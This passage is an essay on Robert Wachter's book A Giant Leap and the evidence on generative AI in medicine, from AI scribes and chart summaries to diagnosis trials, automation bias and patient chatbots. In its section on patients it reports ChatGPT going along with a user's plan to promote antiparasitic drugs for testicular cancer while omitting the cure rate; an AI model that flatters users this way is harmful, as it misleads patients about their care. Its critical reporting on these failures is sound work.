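# Robert Wachter's A Giant Leap: the case for generative AI in health care

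## The book, its argument and its reception

*A Giant Leap* is a book about generative AI in health care by Robert Wachter, an American physician who chairs the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Portfolio, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published it on 3 February 2026. Generative AI produces text, images or speech on request. In medicine it is mostly chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue it and answer questions. Wachter argues that these tools can improve American health care without being perfect, because many patients now get such poor care.

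Wachter joined the UCSF faculty in 1990 after a residency there, according to the Health Populi blog post *Dr. Wachter Bets on a Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026). He made his name in hospital medicine. In 1996 he coined the word "hospitalist" for a doctor who looks after people only during their hospital stay, and his publisher's page for *A Giant Leap* (2026) calls the field the fastest-growing specialty in the history of medicine. He also spent a decade studying patient safety, the prevention of harm caused by medical care itself, which gave him high hopes for computers. In *AI* (2026), a May interview for the health-policy organisation KFF, he recalled expecting them to do away with illegible handwriting and suggest the right diagnosis or treatment. *The Digital Doctor* (2015), which he now calls a grumpy book, describes what happened instead.

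### Medical computing before 2022

The first medical AI programs chained together rules written by experts, in the form "if the patient has these findings, then consider this disease". MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that recommended antibiotics, had several hundred of these rules. Such programs could do well on narrow problems, but someone had to write and update every rule, and a doctor had to enter each case in a form that the rules could match. MYCIN never went into routine use. IBM's Watson seemed to overcome these limits when it beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM used the Watson name to build a health business. Colliver (2023), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Transform Health Care*, a UCSF news article, called that venture "vaunted but ultimately doomed".

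Electronic health records, the software that holds a patient's notes, results, orders and bills, spread only after the 2009 federal stimulus package set aside $30 billion for them. *The problems with government mandated healthcare technology* (2026), a post on the blog Free Market Alternative, excerpts a review of *A Giant Leap* in which David Shaywitz, a lecturer at Harvard Medical School, retells Wachter's account of the consequences. Once the record was electronic, administrators, regulators and insurers could "shape what the doctor did in real time", and the documentation grew. Online portals then gave patients their test results with no help in reading them. Someone who saw a low magnesium level and an abnormal heart tracing would reasonably message the doctor, who might find a hundred such messages waiting after a day in clinic.

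In *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), an episode of the physicians' podcast KevinMD, Wachter said he had failed to understand the productivity paradox, in which new information technology often brings little gain until people reorganise the work around it. UCSF is a good example. In *AI and Healthcare*, a late 2025 interview that Smith introduces, Wachter told the doctors who host the GeriPal podcast that UCSF's record system probably cost a billion dollars. The hospital then paid about a hundred people $30 an hour to sit in on visits and type for its busiest doctors.

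Wachter came to see electronic records as a foundation for further change, having first mistaken them for the whole task, and *The Digital Doctor* ends with a hopeful chapter on what might follow. Lerner's review of that earlier book, *The Robot Will See You Now*, describes the hospital he imagined, with wall-size screens for remote examinations and no call buttons, since a patient in pain would simply speak and a nurse would appear on the screen. Shaywitz reports that the new book divides digital transformation into four stages (digitising information, connecting it, analysing it and acting on it) and places health care still at the second. Getting data out of health systems or insurers, Wachter writes, "often feels like dragging an anchor through the sand". A language model can read a messy note from another hospital only if that hospital has shared it.

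### The change of mind

Wachter dates his conversion to 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT and he first tried it. Most of the useful information in a medical record is free text written by doctors and nurses. Older software could do little with that text and could not handle questions phrased the way doctors ask them. Wachter told KevinMD that a reference program could give the usual dose of a blood thinner but had no answer for an 82-year-old with a clot in the lung who had bled from the gut three years earlier, had weak kidneys and weighed 243 pounds. A language model gave an answer similar to a colleague's.

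The chronology makes the conversion look less sudden. In the same interview he recalled thinking, early on, that a chatbot's passing the medical board exams was no more impressive than Watson's quiz win. A year after ChatGPT's release he published a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, and Colliver described him as bullish. Yet when the GeriPal hosts interviewed him in April 2024 he was, in Smith's words, "on the fence" about whether AI held more promise or more peril. Wachter himself recalled leaning slightly towards optimism. By their second interview, in late 2025, he called himself quite optimistic. So he seems to have moved from tentative hope to firm hope, which is a smaller change than a move from doubt to belief.

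Wachter's view had grown firmer for several reasons. Hallucinations, the false statements that an AI presents as fact, had become much rarer. Vendors had learned to have doctors and nurses work alongside their engineers, and UCSF had a much stronger process for vetting tools than it had ten years before. He also thought that medicine was adopting AI at about the right speed, with professional caution slowing it down and desperate need speeding it up. These are his impressions as a department chair at UCSF, a leading hospital in San Francisco, and he grants that it may be a little ahead of most places.

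The publisher had approached Wachter in February 2024, two months before the interview in which he was undecided, and the writing took a year and a half. He conducted about 110 interviews and loaded the transcripts into NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions from a user's own documents, so that he could retrieve everything the interviewees had said about a topic such as regulation. He asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude for a better phrasing or a metaphor when a paragraph did not quite work, and judged that it improved the passage about three times in four. He maintains that every word in the book is his, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his account unless he means that he chose and approved them all.

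### The argument

Wachter starts from the state of care without AI. In *Stop Worrying, and Let A.I. Help Save Your Life*, a *New York Times* op-ed of 19 January 2026 (the blog Up@dawn 2.0 copied its closing paragraphs), he borrows a line that he elsewhere credits to Joe Biden: "Don't compare me to the Almighty, compare me to the alternative." The alternative he describes is a city where a new patient can hardly find a primary care doctor, a therapist costs $300 an hour, and someone just diagnosed with cancer must navigate alone between oncologist, infusion centre and insurer.

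Publishers Weekly's trade review, *A Giant Leap*, quotes the book as stating that medical mistakes severely harm or kill nearly one million Americans every year. The closest match in the research, and probably the source, is *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023), which estimated that diagnostic errors kill 371,000 Americans a year and permanently disable 424,000, a total of 795,000. The Institute of Medicine's older report, *To Err Is Human*, fits less well. According to *What Practices Will Most Improve Safety*, it reported more than a million injuries and nearly 100,000 deaths a year, but that total is over a million and does not single out severe injuries. It also came from studies that were already nearly a decade old when the report appeared.

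Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated the figure of 795,000 people by taking rates of error and harm for a set of dangerous diseases from the literature, combining them with national figures on how many people get those diseases, and extrapolating to the rest of medicine. Their plausible range runs from 598,000 to 1,023,000, and more conservative assumptions brought the estimate down to 549,000, so "hundreds of thousands" is about as precise as the evidence allows. Earlier estimates had ranged from 40,000 to 4 million a year, according to Newman-Toker in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Report Highlights Public Health Impact of Serious Harms From Diagnostic Error*. If this study is the source, "nearly one million" rounds the central estimate up by about a quarter. But the study leaves out surgical mistakes and drug mix-ups, so the toll of all medical error should be higher.

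That is still an appalling baseline, and the comparison Wachter asks for is fair. But a poor baseline does not show that a given tool improves on it. When Smith asked whether he might wish in five years that he had called the book a giant letdown, Wachter said he doubted it, partly because "we can't get much worse". His own earlier book is the best evidence against that reassurance. Electronic records also entered a system that everyone knew was failing, and by his account they made parts of it worse, especially burnout.

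In the op-ed, Wachter still calls for close vetting of AI that acts without a clinician's supervision and of AI inside machines such as insulin pumps and surgical robots, where a mistake can be catastrophic and a doctor has little chance to catch it. He also wants rules for tools that patients use directly for diagnosis or psychotherapy.

Wachter next argues that hospitals should start with jobs where an error does little damage, such as drafting visit notes, summarising long charts, or writing the letters that ask insurers to approve treatments. Success there builds what he calls a reservoir of trust. He is certain that AI will one day kill a patient. If that happens early, he told KevinMD, it could set the field back five years. After years of good service, though, a hospital may be able to show that the old way of working would have killed ten people in the same situation, and the public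 may listen.

Wachter's model is the driverless taxi. He rides in a Waymo about once a week in San Francisco and sometimes naps on the way. Waymo's taxis came after carmakers had sold cruise control and automatic braking, and after driverless cars had then covered millions of miles with a person at the wheel watching for mistakes. A car from Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco and nearly killed her. By Wachter's account, Cruise was out of business within a year.

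The public record of that crash, in October 2023, complicates the lesson. A human driver hit the woman first and threw her into the Cruise car's path. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, partly because, it said, Cruise had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise lost trust because of how it handled the accident as well as the accident itself, so a hospital that wants to survive its first patient death caused by AI would need to be candid about it, even if its software had already written many good notes.

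The analogy has a second problem. Waymo's supervised miles tested the same skill that the cars later used alone, but a program's ability to write accurate notes is very little evidence that it can diagnose a stroke. Starting with paperwork may win goodwill, which matters, but the medical equivalent of those supervised miles would be a long period in which AI proposes diagnoses and somebody records how often it is wrong. The safest early tools would also do little to reduce the figure of nearly one million, if that figure does come from diagnostic errors.

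The last part of the argument comes directly from the productivity paradox. Wachter told KFF that AI's usefulness now depends largely on how well hospitals change their processes and training, and he describes the book as less about the technology than about the system it enters. He thinks AI starts with an advantage over electronic records because anyone can ask it a question in plain English. In Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), a March interview, he calls AI's rapid rise in health care "the greatest experiment in the history of medicine" and sees some signs that the industry has learned from its mistakes.

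According to the Kirkus Reviews notice of *A Giant Leap* (2025), the safeguards Wachter counts on include medicine's aversion to risk, its powerful incumbents and its byzantine payment structures. These features also make medicine hard to reorganise. His case depends on their being strong enough to stop reckless uses of AI without preventing hospitals from redesigning the work. He judges, mostly from experience, that the balance is about right.

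### General AI and other large risks

Much of the public debate about AI concerns artificial general intelligence, which Wachter describes as AI that is smarter than any human about everything. In the late-2025 interview, he said he does not care whether it arrives, except for its use in building bioweapons or "screwing up the planet in all sorts of other ways". He thinks the models are already good enough for health care, and that the remaining questions there are about billing rules, culture, training and regulation. When he took on the book, he bet that no second shock on the scale of ChatGPT's release would make it obsolete. He believed he had won the bet because eighteen months of news had required only two or three pages of new material.

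This is plausible as a claim about the next few years in hospitals, but weaker as a reason to set the matter aside. An AI that outdid every human at everything would also outdo them at redesigning billing and workflow, which Wachter treats as the bottleneck. He acknowledged to KevinMD in April 2026 that four years earlier he would have said much of what AI now does could never happen. A month later, when KFF asked what kept him up at night, he named deepfakes and security. The technology that could bring a specialist's advice to a remote town could also produce a deepfake of a trusted doctor telling people to refuse every vaccine. Someone who hacked an insulin pump or a defibrillator could kill its user.

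### Reception and interests

Publishers Weekly gave the book a starred review, called it "evenhanded and insightful" and found its case for a coming golden age in health care convincing. Kirkus Reviews recommended it as essential reading both for people who fear the changes AI will bring and for those who welcome them. Its one reservation was that the book "largely skirts the political battles shaping health care". The criticism is fair, because Wachter's argument relies heavily on payment and regulation, though the same reviewer credits him with recognizing the financial complications and the risk that large technology companies will present their influence as impartial advice. Neither reviewer discusses his narrow view of general AI.

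A retailer's page for Wachter's *A Giant Leap* carries praise from two journals. *Health Affairs* found "an island of calm and thoughtful commentary" amid the hype, and the *Journal of Medical Humanities* called the book a must-read. A seller picked those lines, so they are poor evidence of any reservations the reviewers had. Separately from its review, *Health Affairs* interviewed Wachter on its podcast, *A Health Podyssey*.

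The endorsements that Wachter's speaking agency, the Leigh Bureau, prints on its page *A Giant Leap* deserve even less weight. They come from the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, from Ethan Mollick, a business professor whose writing on AI Wachter recommends in interviews, and from Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo, the editor-in-chief of *JAMA*, which published Wachter's 2023 commentary. The publisher calls the book an "instant national bestseller" but gives no sales figures. Wachter was still promoting the book, and still optimistic, on 30 June 2026, when his wife, the journalist Katie Hafner, who edited some of the book's paragraphs, interviewed him on stage for the Computer History Museum's *A Giant Leap* (2026).

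Wachter has interests in the field he writes about. He has advised technology companies, and he sits on the board of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer that has to work out whom patients will sue when an AI makes a mistake. He says he has no relationship with OpenEvidence, the chatbot for clinicians that he praises most often, though one of its leaders trained and taught in his department.

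## AI tools in doctors' hands

UCSF is giving its doctors generative AI in roughly the order that Wachter recommends. In *Is AI the Cure for Health Care's Biggest Challenges?*, a UCSF Magazine interview published before the book, Ford reports that AI scribes came first, chart summaries were next, and help with diagnosis and treatment would follow. The stakes rise at each stage, and doctors are supposed to check the output every time, so this approach depends heavily on how well they can do that.

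### Scribes

An AI scribe records a visit and drafts the note. The doctor asks the patient's permission and starts a recording on a phone. Speech-recognition software transcribes the audio, and a language model then removes the small talk and sorts the rest under standard headings such as history, examination, assessment and plan. The doctor has to say examination findings, such as a tender abdomen, aloud because the software has only the audio to work from. An emergency doctor who writes the newsletter Inside Medicine described pressing "create note" on leaving the room and finding a finished note on the computer moments later, ready to paste into the record.

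The software can mishear a word, and the model can leave out a detail or add one. Euan Ashley, who interviewed Wachter for Stanford Medicine's *Robert Wachter on the Digital Doctor, the Trust Gap* (2026), saw an error of this kind in his first clinic with an AI scribe. The scribe's note included something he had forgotten, but it also listed a drug the patient was not taking. He had read three words past the mistake before he caught it.

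Two randomised trials from 2025 measured how much time scribes save. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties at UCLA to use one of two commercial scribes or work as usual for two months. Doctors given Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5% relative to the comparison group. For those given Microsoft's DAX, the difference was 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits, so the effect was probably larger in the visits where they used it.

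The other trial was smaller and more encouraging. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being*, Afshar and colleagues (2025) gave an AI scribe to 66 clinicians in Wisconsin on staggered dates, so they could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The scribe saved them about half an hour of documentation a day. Their burnout scores fell significantly, but their sense of professional fulfilment did not clearly rise.

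A larger study across several medical centres came out in *JAMA* in 2026. According to Particle News' *JAMA Study Finds AI Scribes Save Minutes, Not Evenings*, clinicians who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patients, or about 3% of that time. Their after-hours work did not fall significantly. The researchers did not assign the scribes at random, as TUN's *AI Scribes Ease Doctors' Paperwork, Modestly Cut EHR Time* points out, so the adopters may already have differed from their colleagues.

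The results on burnout look better than those on time. UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection* describes a study in which the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from about 52% to 39% after they started using a scribe. That study had no comparison group, and clinicians had used the scribe for only a month, so the improvement may fade as the novelty wears off. But burnout scores also improved in both randomised trials, so I expect some of the relief to last.

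Error rates are the weakest part of the evidence. The UCLA doctors reported occasional inaccuracies that mattered clinically, and there was one mild safety event. These reports leave out any mistakes the doctors missed.

Wachter's claims for scribes are close to these findings. He told Tradeoffs that a scribe is "a single" in baseball terms, not a home run. In March 2026 he told Medical Economics that scribes do not completely solve the problem of "pajama time", the hours of charting that doctors do at home. In April he acknowledged to Medical Economics that the savings were smaller than early projections of five to ten minutes a visit. He now most values that doctors can look at their patients again. He also told Health Affairs that UCSF's doctors would threaten to quit if the hospital turned off their scribes, which no one ever said about electronic records.

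### Chart summaries

One in five patients at UCSF has a chart of more than 600 pages, and a doctor may have three minutes to read it before a visit. A summary tool collects the notes and gives them to a language model with instructions about what the reader needs.

Stanford has tested an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries, the accounts of a hospital stay that go to the doctors who take over. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the tool writes a draft, refines it and checks it for hallucinations, linking each statement to the note it came from. For ten weeks it emailed drafts overnight to the 11 hospitalists on one ward, who could use, edit or ignore them. Stanford (2026) reported that errors were rare and that burnout fell significantly. Median documentation time fell by up to 2.9 minutes for five of seven doctors. The change was not statistically significant, but two-thirds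 of the doctors felt that the tool saved them time. A pilot this small could easily miss an uncommon but dangerous error.

A check for hallucinations also doesn't catch false statements already in the chart. Wachter's example is "PE", which can mean physical exam or pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Someone misread the first as the second, and doctors copied the mistake through a patient's chart for 20 years. *Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012), published on a federal patient-safety website, describes a similar case. A 78-year-old man came to an emergency department with chest pain, and his record listed a history of PE. When the doctor went to explain why he needed a scan for a new clot, the patient said he had never had a clot. The doctor searched the record and found that "PE" had first appeared nearly a decade earlier, where it plainly meant physical exam.

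A summary tool like Stanford's would probably repeat this error. It checks each statement against the notes, and here years of notes support the false diagnosis. The link would help only a doctor who kept clicking back to the original entry, because the nearest copy would look convincing. Hirschtick worried that the diagnosis might return even after the correction, since many entries in the record confirmed it and only one refuted it. A language model that gives weight to repetition would be prone to the same error.

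A model could do better if its makers told it to look for contradictions. Someone who has had a clot in the lung, for example, should have a scan that showed it and a prescription for a blood thinner. A computer can quickly search 600 pages for either, which is tedious for a doctor. A hospital could test this by planting false diagnoses in copies of old charts and counting how many reach the summary. If Ashley hadn't noticed the wrong drug, it would have entered the chart as a fact. The test would be worth running before hospitals routinely use scribes and summaries together, because a summary can repeat a scribe's mistake.

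The comparison with current practice somewhat favours AI. Doctors already copy a lot of old text into their notes. In research Hirschtick cites, it made up more than half of the information in progress notes, and 10% of patients' records contained a copying error with a high potential for harm. In his case, though, the error came to light because a doctor talked to the patient.

### OpenEvidence and the curbside consult

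UpToDate, a library of articles that experts write and revise, was the main reference for American hospital doctors for about two decades. It had replaced textbooks. Wachter told KevinMD that he once gave his residents a copy of his new textbook of hospital medicine and found six months later that nobody had opened it. He said that until about 2024 every resident at UCSF would have named UpToDate as their main reference, and that every one would now name OpenEvidence. He learned of OpenEvidence from residents, including his daughter and son-in-law.

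OpenEvidence searches medical journals and professional societies' guidelines for passages relevant to a question, and a language model uses them to write an answer with references. Fabrication is less likely than when a model answers from memory, and the doctor can open the sources. Wachter told Smith that he now uses UpToDate mainly to read whole chapters, because OpenEvidence can handle detailed questions about a single patient that older reference programs could not.

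Doctors used to take such a question to a specialist they met in the corridor, in what they call a curbside consult. Wachter told Health Affairs that he used to get two or three of these in a morning and now gets ten or twelve, mostly from OpenEvidence. He is probably asking questions he would not have asked before, which is a real gain for a generalist.

UpToDate has since built its own AI interface. Wachter sees an argument for it because the experts who write UpToDate's chapters know which studies are good, and he is unsure whether OpenEvidence can identify them. His enthusiasm for OpenEvidence rests on his own experience and on how quickly doctors switched to it. Doctors can judge very well whether a tool is convenient, but its popularity is weak evidence that their patients are doing better.

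AI tools may also lead doctors to consult each other less in the corridor. Wachter has described a similar change in radiology. When X-rays were on film, medical teams ended their rounds in the radiology department, where a radiologist talked through the images with them. Doctors stopped going once they could see the images on any screen, and Wachter said in The Doctor's Art's *AI and the Biggest Experiment in Medicine* that nobody he knew had predicted it. If corridor consults also disappear, doctors could lose the help of a specialist who may notice that they are asking the wrong question, or insist on seeing the patient.

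### Diagnosis

"Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that provides the strongest recent evidence that AI can diagnose. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

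These differences are very large. The second result matters more for everyday care, because the journal's cases are famous puzzles that a generalist would normally take to a specialist. Access to reference materials also matters. In an earlier version of the research, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), the doctors could not look anything up and got about 20% right.

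A simulated case still leaves out much of a doctor's work. The answers come as clear text, while a real patient may be confused, frightened or vague about when the pain began. Nobody has to notice that the patient looks grey. Published cases also have a definite diagnosis, but many real patients get better without one, and an eager search for rare diseases harms them. The study shows that the AI reasons better than generalists from the information it requests. Finding out whether patients would do better requires a trial in a hospital.

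After trying AI tools on the wards for ten days, Wachter guessed that they saved him 10 to 15% of his time. That guess may be unreliable, because most doctors in the Stanford pilot felt they saved time but the measurements could not confirm it. Even if he is right, a time saving is little evidence that his diagnoses improved. Hospitalists spend much of their day talking to families, coordinating specialists and arranging care after discharge, and a tool that is excellent at diagnosis does not shorten those jobs much.

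### The doctor as a safety check

Wachter wants a doctor to review AI's diagnoses for now, though he thinks people are bad at this kind of reviewing. He told Stanford Medicine that a tool that was right half the time would be worthless, and one that was always right would need no checking. For the foreseeable future, hospitals will have tools that are accurate enough to be useful but still need a human to watch for errors. According to The Hospitalist, he has called it "inherently unsafe" to use people as a safeguard in this way.

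Part of the trouble is that people miss rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures resembling airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. So as an AI improves, its remaining errors become harder for a reviewer to catch.

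Fluent writing makes it harder to stay alert when checking AI's work. Ashley said that his AI scribe's note was so well written that his brain "nodded off slightly" as he proofread it. People also defer to machines that show no sign of intelligence. *The Digital Doctor* describes a child at UCSF who survived a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, 39 pills in all. Wachter recalled on *The Doctor's Art* that staff thought the number was strange but assumed that the computer must be right.

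A doctor who reviews an AI's answers can also overrule a correct one. Suppose the AI is right in 97 cases out of 100, and the doctor fixes two of its three errors but wrongly changes four of its correct answers. Together they get 95 right, so the patients would have been better off without the review.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors a set of written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only the usual references. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, but the researchers helped it by writing its prompts and giving it the whole case.

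Later work suggests that how doctors and AI share the task matters a good deal. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which the doctor and the AI each gave an opinion, and the AI then set out where they agreed and differed. The 70 clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not statistically significantly different from the teams' scores. These results are more encouraging for keeping doctors involved than those of the 2024 trial, although the doctors still did not measurably improve on the AI's score.

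These averages reveal little about what happens when the AI is wrong, which is when a reviewer is needed. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half of the doctors saw AI advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the rest saw only correct advice. The first group scored about 73% and the second about 85%. Despite their training, the doctors did not reliably catch the errors, even though half of the cases contained one.

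A human reviewer is still useful for catching some mistakes. Wachter told Stanford Medicine about an AI that mistook a patient's breast shield for her skin on a CT scan and reported her nipples as nodules in both lungs, an error a radiologist would recognize at once. Plausible errors are more worrying. Wachter expects a second AI will eventually be more helpful with those than a tired doctor, though two models trained on similar material may well miss the same errors.

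### Losing skills, or never gaining them

Doctors can catch AI's errors only if they keep the skills that the AI is taking over. Wachter's main evidence that they may lose these skills is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, and their doctors then used it on some days but not others. The study analysed only the 1,443 examinations done without AI. In these, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

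The study does not establish how much of the six-percentage-point drop in the detection rate AI caused. It was an observational comparison of two periods with different patients. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Even with the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before the tool arrived. If deskilling were the whole explanation, the AI should have made up for more of the drop. Deskilling on that scale in such a short time would still be alarming, particularly among specialists who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and I think the study is a good reason to measure it properly.

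Wachter cites an older warning from aviation, the Air France flight that crashed off Brazil after its instruments failed and the pilots had to fly without the automation they were used to. Some lost skills do not matter, and few people regret that they can no longer navigate by the stars. But diagnostic skill matters as long as the AI sometimes fails and somebody has to notice.

The danger for students is never-skilling, or failing to learn a skill in the first place. Wachter told KFF that an expert reading a list of possible diagnoses can see that two are clever and one is absurd. A medical school that stopped teaching diagnostic reasoning, he said, would turn its students "back into laypeople". He chaired a national conference on AI and medical education where participants tried to agree on what to drop from the curriculum. They all agreed on only one topic, the Krebs cycle, a chain of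 chemical reactions that medical students memorise and rarely use again.

Wachter offers several remedies, including planting wrong answers, as airport-security systems do when they show screeners a picture of a gun and IT departments do when they send staff fake phishing emails. The baggage experiment suggests this could help, since people find more errors when errors are common. The trial in Pakistan is discouraging, because its doctors did badly even though half their cases contained errors, but nobody had told them which ones they missed. A hospital that planted errors would presumably tell them. It would also have to make sure that no wrong drug it had planted reached a patient.

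Another remedy Wachter proposes is to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they consult the AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, accuracy did not differ significantly between doctors who did this and those who consulted the AI first. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because Wachter proposes it mainly to keep doctors thinking, and a short experiment cannot show which doctors will still be able to diagnose in five years. The practice also seems to have little downside.

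He would also delay scribes for students, perhaps until they have written fifty notes, as he suggested to KevinMD, because writing a note forces a beginner to decide which facts matter. Fifty is a guess, and the test of competence he also mentions would be a better threshold. UCSF has added someone from the education side to the committees that approve AI tools, since a scribe that is good for a senior doctor may be bad for a student. AI can also help trainees by reviewing recordings of their patient interviews and commenting on them, since a teacher rarely has half an hour to watch one.

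Wachter does not oversell any of this. When Ashley asked whether he had ideas for keeping doctors vigilant, he answered: "Almost none."

### Who is liable

If doctors cannot be relied on to stay vigilant, it is odd to hold the reviewing doctor responsible for every lapse. When the AI goes wrong, the patient will sue the doctor. Wachter told Health Populi that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, had asked him whether it is fair to make a doctor the human in the loop when the AI sounds human, has been right the last 20 times and then goes wrong.

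Wachter expects the law to adjust. Courts and billing systems now call for a doctor's name on the decision, and he thinks this will keep doctors involved longer than the evidence alone would justify. But he told Smith that if an AI can do a job as safely as a doctor at far lower cost, hospitals will use it, and injured patients will sue the hospital or the company that made the AI.

That may be right for AI that works alone, but it doesn't answer Mello's question for the doctor who signs an AI's draft. The hospital chooses the tool and decides how many drafts a doctor must review in an hour, and the vendor is best placed to know how often the tool fails. A doctor who ignores an obvious error should still be held responsible for it. But when a doctor misses a plausible error late in a long shift, the hospital and the vendor had more power to prevent the harm, so it would be fairer for them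 to carry most of the liability.

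## Patients who consult AI, and care without a doctor

When a patient asks a chatbot about a symptom, there is usually no doctor to check the answer. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information. Wachter told Scientific American that the use of such tools had doubled in a year and would probably double again. He encourages patients to use them, but he also told KevinMD that patients' use of these tools was probably the scariest part of medical AI, because it had spread so fast with no regulation.

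### The same chatbot in different hands

Wachter thinks a chatbot can serve him well and a patient badly because he is better at choosing what to tell it and judging its answer. A doctor may have a thousand facts about a case and has learned which ten belong in the question. Wachter told Smith that a patient with constipation has no idea whether to mention a family history or a cat. Patients also lack the expertise to spot an absurd suggestion in the answer.

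In late 2025 *The Washington Post* asked Wachter to grade 12 real conversations with ChatGPT. In *Doctor warns ChatGPT’s medical advice swings from ‘perfect 10’ to ‘scary’*, Fowler describes picking them from 47,000 that users had made public, perhaps without realising it, by creating links to share. Wachter gave four answers a perfect 10 and four a failing score, and the average was 6.5. He said of one answer, about an uncommon liver problem, "I would have gotten this wrong."

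Wachter also gave a perfect score to a reply about a cough. The user had described when it started, how much it hurt and what sort of guidance would help, and ChatGPT gave rough probabilities and listed the changes that should prompt a call to a doctor. He gave a 6 to its reply to someone whose friend had fainted and had pain in the upper abdomen. ChatGPT listed possible causes but never asked how the friend was now.

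The worst answer scored 1. A user wanted help telling a man with a testicular tumour about fenbendazole and ivermectin, two drugs for parasites. ChatGPT wrote a jokey message that recommended looking into both and finding an "open-minded" doctor. It left out that standard treatment cures about 95% of testicular cancers. When Fowler tried the same request on a newer version in November, ChatGPT said there was little human evidence for the drugs but still omitted the cure rate. Wachter raised the score to 3.

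Fowler chose the conversations and one doctor graded them, so four failures in 12 is not an error rate. The cases are more useful for showing what kinds of mistake occur. The tumour case doesn't fit Wachter's explanation very well, because the user had given ChatGPT everything it needed to mention the cure rate. It went along with a bad idea, and a better-informed question might not have prevented that.

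Soon afterwards Wachter told Smith's podcast that he had underestimated how dangerous it could be for patients to use these tools by themselves.

### Trials with lay users

The best test of his explanation is a randomised study that Andrew Bean and colleagues led from Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Lin gives the main numbers in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The researchers assigned 1,298 British adults to work through medical scenarios with one of three chatbots or with a source of their own choice, typically a search engine. When given the full text of the ten scenarios, the chatbots alone named the condition 95% of the time and the right course of action 56% of the time. People using the same chatbots got 34% and 44%, and the control group did at least as well.

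Participants often left out facts the chatbot needed. According to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*, some also misunderstood or ignored the options it offered. Bean told Riddle about two people who described the same life-threatening condition. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told that person to go to the emergency room. The other left out that phrase, and the chatbot advised taking aspirin and staying home.

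These people were not ill, and each was given the relevant facts in writing. Real patients have more reason to be careful but don't have their symptoms written out for them, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

Wachter often compares AI with the alternative. He told Riddle that chatbot advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's, and he told both KevinMD and KFF that it is better than Google. The Oxford study made nearly that comparison and found no advantage, which counts against his argument. OpenAI replied that the researchers had used an older version of ChatGPT, a fair objection, since models have improved a great deal.

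Newer evidence suggests that the gap has narrowed but not closed. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes a Google system built on its Gemini model. On short written cases, Gemini's five most likely diagnoses included the right one 91.5% of the time. In 1,228 conversations with lay people, the figure was 72.6%. That is a much smaller drop than in the Oxford study, but Bean and colleagues measured what people concluded, while these figures are for the AI's list of five diagnoses, from which someone still has to choose.

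Wachter told KFF that the wrong answers patients get are "not really the fault of the tools", because he would get right ones from the same chatbot. A second study in *Nature Medicine*, which Lin also describes, is hard to reconcile with this. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a version OpenAI launched in January 2026, inviting people to upload their medical records. They used 60 cases written by clinicians and varied each in 16 ways. The tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and impending respiratory failure, it recommended seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours. It also overestimated the urgency of 65% of the cases that could wait.

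No lay person had garbled the details of those cases. OpenAI says the study does not reflect how people use ChatGPT, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the design of such tests accounts for some of the failures. The true rate may therefore be below 52%, but it would have to be far lower for the tool to be safe to rely on in an emergency.

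### A chatbot that takes a history

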